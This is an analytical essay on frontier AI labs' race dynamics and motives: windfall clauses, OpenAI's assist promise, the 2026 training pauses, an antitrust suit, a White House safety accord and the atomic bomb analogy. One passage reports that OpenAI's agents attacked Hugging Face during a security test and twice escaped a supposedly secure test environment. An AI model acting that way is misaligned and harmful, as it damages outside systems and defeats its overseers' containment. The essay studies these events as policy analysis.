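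But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is a good trade, especially as Amodei grants that a company in second place can also lead others to improve. Even a rival that believed everything Amodei says about his motives could still see Anthropic as trying to stay ahead.

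Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's restraint. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that soon after Amodei's first essay in September, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. Admitting evaluators barely slows a company, so this is weak evidence that a rival would copy a real slowdown.

A developer that says it has given up the aim of building a singleton would be more convincing if it also gave up the means to dominate. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would constrain a developer that wanted to rule, whatever it said in public, if inspectors could check it, but the public would still have to take each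 company's word if companies interpreted the limit for themselves.

### Shrinking the prize whatever the motive

Because motives are hard to check, some proposals would change what the winner gets. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one in their 2020 report *The Windfall Clause*. A developer would promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, it would give

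- nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output,
- 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output,
- 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent,
- half of anything beyond that.

If the world economy produced $100 trillion a year and the company made a profit of $2 trillion, it would give away $209 billion, or about a tenth of that profit.

Taking a tenth off a prize of 3B lowers the racing hurdle in Gan's model only from 8.25 to 7.9 percent. A clause that took two thirds of the prize would slow the labs as much as giving up dominance worth that share, but only if it spared their ordinary business. If labs gave away half of both the prize and their ordinary business, their speed wouldn't change, because what they could gain by hurrying and what they could lose in a catastrophe would both halve.

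Companies might be willing to sign a windfall clause. In Bova and colleagues' model, firms benefit from joining one under a wide range of conditions, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. But the clause covers only money, so a founder who wants to rule could sign it without giving up what he cares about most. Nobody could make him pay if he gained a decisive strategic advantage.

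Open publication removes the lead a lab could gain by going faster, so it reduces the chance of winning either money or power that way. Gan considers an ideal version in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once and all of them build on one shared frontier. No lab can then get ahead, so hurrying doesn't improve its odds.

The hazard externality also disappears. On a shared frontier, a lab's extra research changes the finishing date and the danger in the same proportion, so the lab weighs the two as the whole group would. In the model, the labs then slow to an average of 0.06 percent research without any rule about speed.

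Real publication falls short of this. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, which in Gan's main case multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6. It can also keep some of its work private. Foreign rivals and people who want to build something dangerous can read whatever it does publish.

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

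If one of Gan's three labs dropped out, takeoff would last 27.7 months and the risk would be 53 percent. Those figures probably overstate the benefit of the promise, since the leader would also gain the third lab's chips and researchers. The promise could also concentrate power, because a lab that helps the leader leaves it with one fewer competitor, whereas a windfall clause distributes the winner's money.

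OpenAI has shown no public sign of ever acting on the promise. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023. Reuters reported that the board, which had just dismissed Altman, approached Anthropic about a merger and that Amodei declined. The board did this during a fight over who should run the company, so the approach is poor evidence that it was carrying out the charter. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in late 2026, despite Anthropic's warning that AI might soon speed up its research dramatically.

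This didn't clearly break the promise, because OpenAI could decide for itself which projects were safe enough and close enough to AGI. When the leaders are only months apart, each can also say that nobody else is about to reach AGI first. The promise was weakest in a close race, the situation it was meant for. OpenAI also seems to have changed its mind about competition. In 2018 it worried about a race late in AGI development that left no time for precautions, but in November 2026 its leaders wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

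### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic added that any pause would need the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine and that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed. OpenAI had argued a day before Anthropic's statement that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone.

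OpenAI was the first of the two to stop any work, pausing some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks in August. It then kept its largest planned run on hold, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026). The pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. OpenAI paused training again in September because its agents had escaped a supposedly secure test environment for a second time, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

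Pressure for revenue evidently didn't override every other concern, since the August pause came at a bad time for business. Liu notes that some investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue, which had grown 18 percent in a quarter while the company's operating loss rose to $12.3 billion. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

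The pauses are weak evidence about whether a lab wants dominance, however. Someone who wanted to rule through AI would need it to obey him, so he too would stop when his agents escaped. Outsiders also couldn't rule out less noble motives, and Liu describes suspicions online that labs could use safety as an excuse to pause a training run that was going badly.

OpenAI was short of compute as well. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September, at about the time Altman told staff he might try to coordinate a pause with rivals. Altman gave a reason that would also appeal to a purely commercial company. He said shifting attention to safety would have a downside, but would maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (*OpenAI CEO Sam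 Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, Bloomberg, 2026).

Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain as a reaction to trouble, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It was moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work, including several of its most senior leaders in capability research.

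Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company therefore had plenty of cash to cover the delay, but also new shareholders who might dislike it.

The six-week delay itself probably changed little. Lifland estimates that it pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

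Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the median effect of both, assuming that they apply throughout takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
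| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei is therefore asking everyone to accept about four times as much restraint as Anthropic has accepted alone. A sincere leader who feared falling behind would do this, but so would one who wanted to look responsible without losing ground. Anthropic evidently made a small sacrifice while Amodei still had a defensive motive towards authoritarian states. This does not show how long it would have waited if he had not had that motive.

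### The petition, the lawsuit and the accord

In July, before their companies acted, staff at frontier labs published an open letter about pacing the frontier, which Mowshowitz links to when he asks what the phrase means in practice. The letter is evidence that some of them wanted a slower race, even though many lab employees own shares that rise with their company's success. But most employees don't decide how much compute goes to research, and we can't tell from the letter what the founders wanted. An engineer could also sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still work hard to keep her own lab ahead in the meantime.

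Talking about a joint slowdown also carries legal risk. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had already asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate.

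American law allows some cooperation of this kind. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and safety standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. He suggests treating an agreement about the pace of research differently from one about prices, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

The suit matters for judging motives because it gives a company that wants only profit a good reason to refuse a joint slowdown, and a company that wanted dominance could give the same reason. The allegation isn't evidence that the four companies had agreed to anything.

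On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection:

- controls inside each company to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour,
- an internal team that checks those controls,
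- an independent outside auditor or evaluator,
- a committee of the board that oversees the results.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves.

Gan expects the accord to leave the race as fast as before, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much from getting ahead. The audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by going faster. If audits made safety research a quarter more productive, the risk at the old speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. The labs would then raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent. If every lab had to put a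 quarter of its compute into safety, the labs would put all the rest into research and leave nothing for customers.

Signing required so little of the companies that it is almost no evidence of what they want. The audits are about what the models might do. None of the four layers covers what a company's leaders intend to do with a lead, so a founder who hoped to rule could have signed as readily as one with no such hope.

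### The bomb project after Germany

The United States began its atomic bomb programme largely because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but it continued the programme after that fear had gone. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. Germany surrendered the following May. The Americans tested their bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

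The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Hardly anyone followed him. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that colleagues most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the work than after the German surrender.

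The rival's weakness had been thoroughly verified, but the work did not slow down. By then the project had its own staff, factories and momentum, much as OpenAI did after Musk left. This supports the view that giving up a defensive motive late in a race may change little, even if the race would not have started without it.

The comparison with the atomic bomb project has serious limits. The United States was still at war with Japan, so the government had an urgent new use for the bomb, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The bomb was also nearly finished, while AI developers still have expensive choices to make about what to build next. One government paid for everything and could have stopped the work with a single order. No AI company can stop the race that way, so the analogy is too optimistic in this respect. It may also be too pessimistic, because AI companies,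 unlike the bomb project, have customers who would pay for safer and slower products.

### Whether agreements matter more

Giving up the aim of building a singleton might help mainly by making an agreement possible, rather than by slowing each developer. In Gan's model, an enforced agreement has a far larger effect than any change of motive. A developer that wants to dominate can't honestly accept an agreement that stops anyone from gaining a lead, and rivals who fear its dominance won't expect it to comply. In the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, the sides needed much more trust to pause if they believed the winner would take everything, so a modest change in what rivals believed about each other could decide whether they paused.

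Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk from superintelligence very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States can't get the time it needs just by staying ahead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

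Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he would keep export controls and thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If Chinese negotiators hear that democracies must build AI first, they may reasonably conclude that the United States wants a lead it would never give up. Dropping that aim could make talks easier even if it didn't directly affect how fast Anthropic worked.

On the other hand, good inspection can replace a lot of trust. A founder who wants to rule the world can't race if inspectors see every large training run. And developers without that ambition would still have reasons to cheat, since the labs in Gan's model go faster than the common rule allows even without a contest. Two governments could both give up on a decisive lead and still fail to agree about chips or the inspection of military laboratories.

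Giving up the aim would probably help an agreement most when inspection is good but imperfect. If inspectors would usually catch a lab that sought a secret six-month lead, the lab might risk discovery for a 16 percent gain but not for an 8 percent gain.
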